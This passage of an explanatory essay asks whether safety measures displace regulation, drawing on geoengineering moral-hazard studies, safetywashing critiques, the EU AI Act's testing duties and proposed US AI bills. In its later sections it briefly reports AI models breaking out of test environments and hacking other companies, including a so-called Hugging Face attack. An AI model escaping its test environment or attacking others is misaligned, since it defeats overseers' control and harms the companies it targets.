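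Participants made these hypothetical choices in surveys that took about five minutes, and nobody checked whether they still felt the same a week later. A 15-point fall in support also doesn't necessarily lower the chance that a law passes by 15 points, so these results can't supply a value for Δ. They show that displacement can happen, even among people who know that the tax would do more than the nudge.

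### Does hearing about geoengineering weaken support for cutting emissions?

Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, resembles a safety device more closely than an energy nudge does. Reflecting sunlight back into space, for instance, would cool the planet without stopping the emissions that warm it. Many climate scientists have therefore worried that even discussing geoengineering would weaken the will to cut emissions, a worry they call moral hazard.

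Merk and Wagner (2023) describe the evidence as mixed. Several early surveys suggested that learning about reflecting sunlight might lead people to do less about emissions, but people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given can skew such surveys. In the first controlled experiment to record what people did rather than what they said, with about 650 participants, those who learned about reflecting sunlight did more about emissions, perhaps because the idea frightened them.

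Merk and Wagner then ran a much larger test on Facebook, with about 340,000 participants, described in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation*. Compared with ordinary climate posts, posts about geoengineering did not change people's willingness to support a large American environmental nonprofit. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action* (2024), only the most extreme wording made a difference. A post that described solar geoengineering as "Big Oil's latest excuse" and called the architects of Republican climate policy "madmen" increased engagement among conservatives.

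Laboratory games have given conflicting results. In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, groups of players decided how much to spend on cutting emissions and whether to use geoengineering. The study found no evidence that geoengineering displaced emissions cuts, and related work found that the threat of geoengineering could make players cooperate more. *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* gave one player in each group the role of policymaker. As the title indicates, the harm came from anticipating moral hazard, not from people actually giving up on emissions cuts. Fear of displacement can therefore do harm itself if it leads policymakers to reject a useful measure. *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly criticizes people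 who oppose even safe field research.

The energy nudge displaced support and geoengineering mostly didn't, perhaps partly because the nudge looked painless and sufficient while geoengineering sounds desperate. A fingerprint lock on a pistol is probably more like the nudge. The experiments also measured support differently. The carbon-tax experiments had people choose between policies, while the Facebook experiment recorded how they responded to posts, which people can ignore for many reasons.

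Neither design can detect displacement that happens through lobbying. In an earlier brief, *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, Wagner called the crowding-out of emissions cuts "clearly real" and predicted that vested interests would use geoengineering as an excuse for inaction. His Facebook results weaken the first claim as it applies to ordinary people, but they don't affect the prediction about vested interests, because a lobbyist can persuade a committee without changing public opinion.

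### When companies prefer the small remedy

Loewenstein later made lobbying a central part of the argument. In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2022), he and the psychologist Nick Chater distinguish measures that work on individuals (the i-frame) from measures that change the system in which individuals live (the s-frame). Both had spent much of their careers on i-frame measures, and they now thought this had been a mistake, with "disappointingly modest" results. More seriously, they worried that they had unintentionally helped corporations that oppose regulation. Such corporations present social problems as failures of individual willpower, and research on improving individual behavior helps them do this.

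The article drew 33 commentaries. Strohminger and Táíwò (2023), in *Structural problems require structural solutions*, accepted the criticism and extended it. Others agreed that behavioral science had concentrated too much on isolated individuals, but objected to setting individual and systemic change against each other. They quoted the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg, who has said that system change needs pressure from large groups of individuals. On this view, a measure that gets people involved in a problem can start a reform movement.

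Cause and effect are also hard to establish. A company that doesn't want regulation will lobby against it whether or not psychologists study willpower. Showing that the research caused a reform to fail would require showing that legislators would otherwise have voted differently. The carbon-tax experiments make such an effect plausible for people answering a survey, but legislators also respond to donors and party leaders.

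Chater and Loewenstein's argument applies much better to some safety devices than to others. It fits the gun industry's giveaway of 37 million safety kits, which depends on each owner using the lock and lets the industry say that it has acted. It also fits parental controls on a chatbot. It hardly fits a built-in lock that the law requires on every pistol, because that changes the product for everybody and requires no action from the owner. Someone persuaded by their argument should oppose relying on voluntary locks, but could still support mandatory passive protection.

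### Faster products and good publicity

AI researchers worry that safety work could backfire by speeding up AI development or by making companies look more responsible than they are.

Some of the researchers who believe that no technical advance is safe in itself also argue that alignment research almost always brings powerful AI sooner. If a company learns to make a model do what people want, it can use the method at once to ship better products and build better tools for its own engineers. Training on human feedback, for example, makes a model both safer and more useful to paying customers. This is good evidence that safety work can have commercial value, but it doesn't show how much sooner products arrived, since nobody knows what companies would have done without that work.

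Safety work has delayed at least one model. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This is the company's own account, and six weeks isn't long, but the delay has a commercial cost.

A company can release models sooner while public support for regulation grows, so faster releases don't necessarily displace deeper reform. They are closer to risk compensation. If a safeguard halves the harm from each use but makes the product attractive enough to triple its use, total harm rises by 50%. Early release can also have benefits. According to the same argument, the quick launch of GPT-4 helped the public understand AI, and holding AI back could let computing power build up and cause a more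 abrupt jump later.

Critics accuse companies of safetywashing when they use safety research as publicity. In AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Dobbe, the system safety researcher, made this charge about the international summit that Britain hosted that November. He argued that companies' technical methods offered only "a safety veneer", and that talk of future superintelligence drew attention away from harms researchers had already documented. He expected certification to help companies keep their products secret. He drew a comparison with the Peanut Corporation of America, whose chief executive had staff retest contaminated peanuts until a test came back negative, and nine people died despite a certification system.

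The peanut case shows that a company can abuse a safety test, but Dobbe's article is an opinion piece and has no data on whether AI safety research changes anyone's view of regulation. Researchers could test this with an experiment like the carbon-tax study, in which they show half the participants a company's safety results and then ask everyone whether the government should license AI models.

Anthropic has long argued that being a leading developer gives it influence in Washington, which it can use to press for adequate laws. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bipartisan bill already before Congress and feared that it could forestall stronger regulation.

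By early December this had not happened. Members of Congress had made stronger proposals, and Amodei had published an outline that included independent testing and government authority to block unsafe models. But Congress hasn't passed anything yet, so the weaker draft could still influence the final law.

The clearest case of a promise being used in place of a law comes from the White House. According to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, President Trump has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation in favor of voluntary commitments, and has called an agreement on safety principles "morally binding". Senator Adam Schiff replied that the profit motive and competition make such commitments hard to keep. The agreement gave the administration an alternative to cite, but Trump had other reasons to oppose regulation, so the agreement may have justified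 his opposition more than it caused it.

### Do safeguards buy time for institutions?

Weinberg hoped that a technological fix would allow time for social change. For AI, the best example is Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos, which gave companies a chance to repair their software. The release also seems to have changed minds in government. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in policy debate after Anthropic announced the model's hacking abilities in April. The shift was most noticeable in the words and actions of Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI.

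That is evidence against the claim that a respite makes people relax. But the announcement both limited the danger and made it public, and officials may well have reacted to the danger rather than to the limits on it. If Anthropic had fixed the problem without telling anyone, there would have been no reason for the debate to shift.

Restricting a model also gains little time by the standards of lawmaking. Estimates of how long open-weight models take to catch up with restricted ones range from about three to ten months. The European Union's AI Act dates from August 2024, and its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began two years later. Most measures in the strongest current American proposal would take effect 18 months after passage, so even a ten-month lead would cover little more than half of the wait. Restricting a model therefore helps most when institutions already have a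 plan and the authority to carry it out.

Amodei's proposal reverses Weinberg's idea by having institutions give engineers more time. He wants the law to slow AI down so that safety research can keep up. For example, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Critics quoted by Common Dreams doubt that this is enough. Representative Greg Casar wrote in reply to Amodei that "Laws are better" than blog posts, and he wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

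### When a company's test becomes a legal duty

As AI developers got better at testing their own models, European legislators made such testing a legal requirement. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using up-to-date methods, including the kind of adversarial testing that developers' red teams were already doing. If technical safety work displaced regulation, one would expect legislators to have lost interest as testing improved.

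The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). According to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself with access to its source code, and require a developer to reduce a risk or, in an extreme case, withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph also warns that the office has too few staff for this work and cites a report recommending at least 160 people by 2030.

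The Hugging Face attack is an early test of these powers. In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about models that had broken out of test environments. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that, as of December 6, the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

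A case could depend on whether the act covers what happens inside a laboratory. The act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it applies to incidents during testing. But Article 55, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, also requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development. The Commission could use that wording to argue that the act applies, though no court has ruled on it.

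In the United States, the tests have only been proposed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main difference | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft in the House, with one Republican sponsor |
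| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Companies would need approval before any release | New Senate bill from Adam Schiff |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards | Revision of a House bill from July |

None of the three is law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on November 26 that the revised FRONTIER Act existed only as a section-by-section summary. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They may have an easier time in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. It adds that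 what Congress will do about AI is still unclear.

One form of displacement did look likely for a while, but it would have come from a federal bill rather than a device. The original FRONTIER Act, which the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes as a national framework, would have barred states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Bullock had criticized a related draft as harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws, though he thought it the best federal framework yet proposed. The revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place, as would the other two proposals.

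Legal duties to test can also be weaker than they look. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a required test is only as strong as the agency that must keep pace with every new model. Representative Ted Lieu's separate AI Kill Switch Act would let the government order a shutdown after a serious incident, but it excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which began during such a test.

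These laws and bills are evidence against displacement, but weaker evidence than they seem. Unlike a safeguard such as a classifier, a test reveals a danger without reducing it. Sponsors of the American bills also point to safeguards that failed. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models escape from test environments and hack other companies. The shifting-the-burden loop would predict such bills, since pressure for reform should rise when the symptom becomes visible. A fairer test of displacement would be whether legislators stayed interested in an AI risk that safeguards had reduced for years without much public alarm.

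The tests may also have influenced which reforms legislators consider. Hashim and colleagues describe all three American proposals as concentrating on evaluating models, which suits dangers that engineers know how to measure. A teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot, or an employer's use of AI to watch its staff, is much harder to find by testing a model before release. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest beyond testing, because its limits on the growth of capabilities would let the government restrict how fast companies develop AI even if all their models so far had passed its tests.
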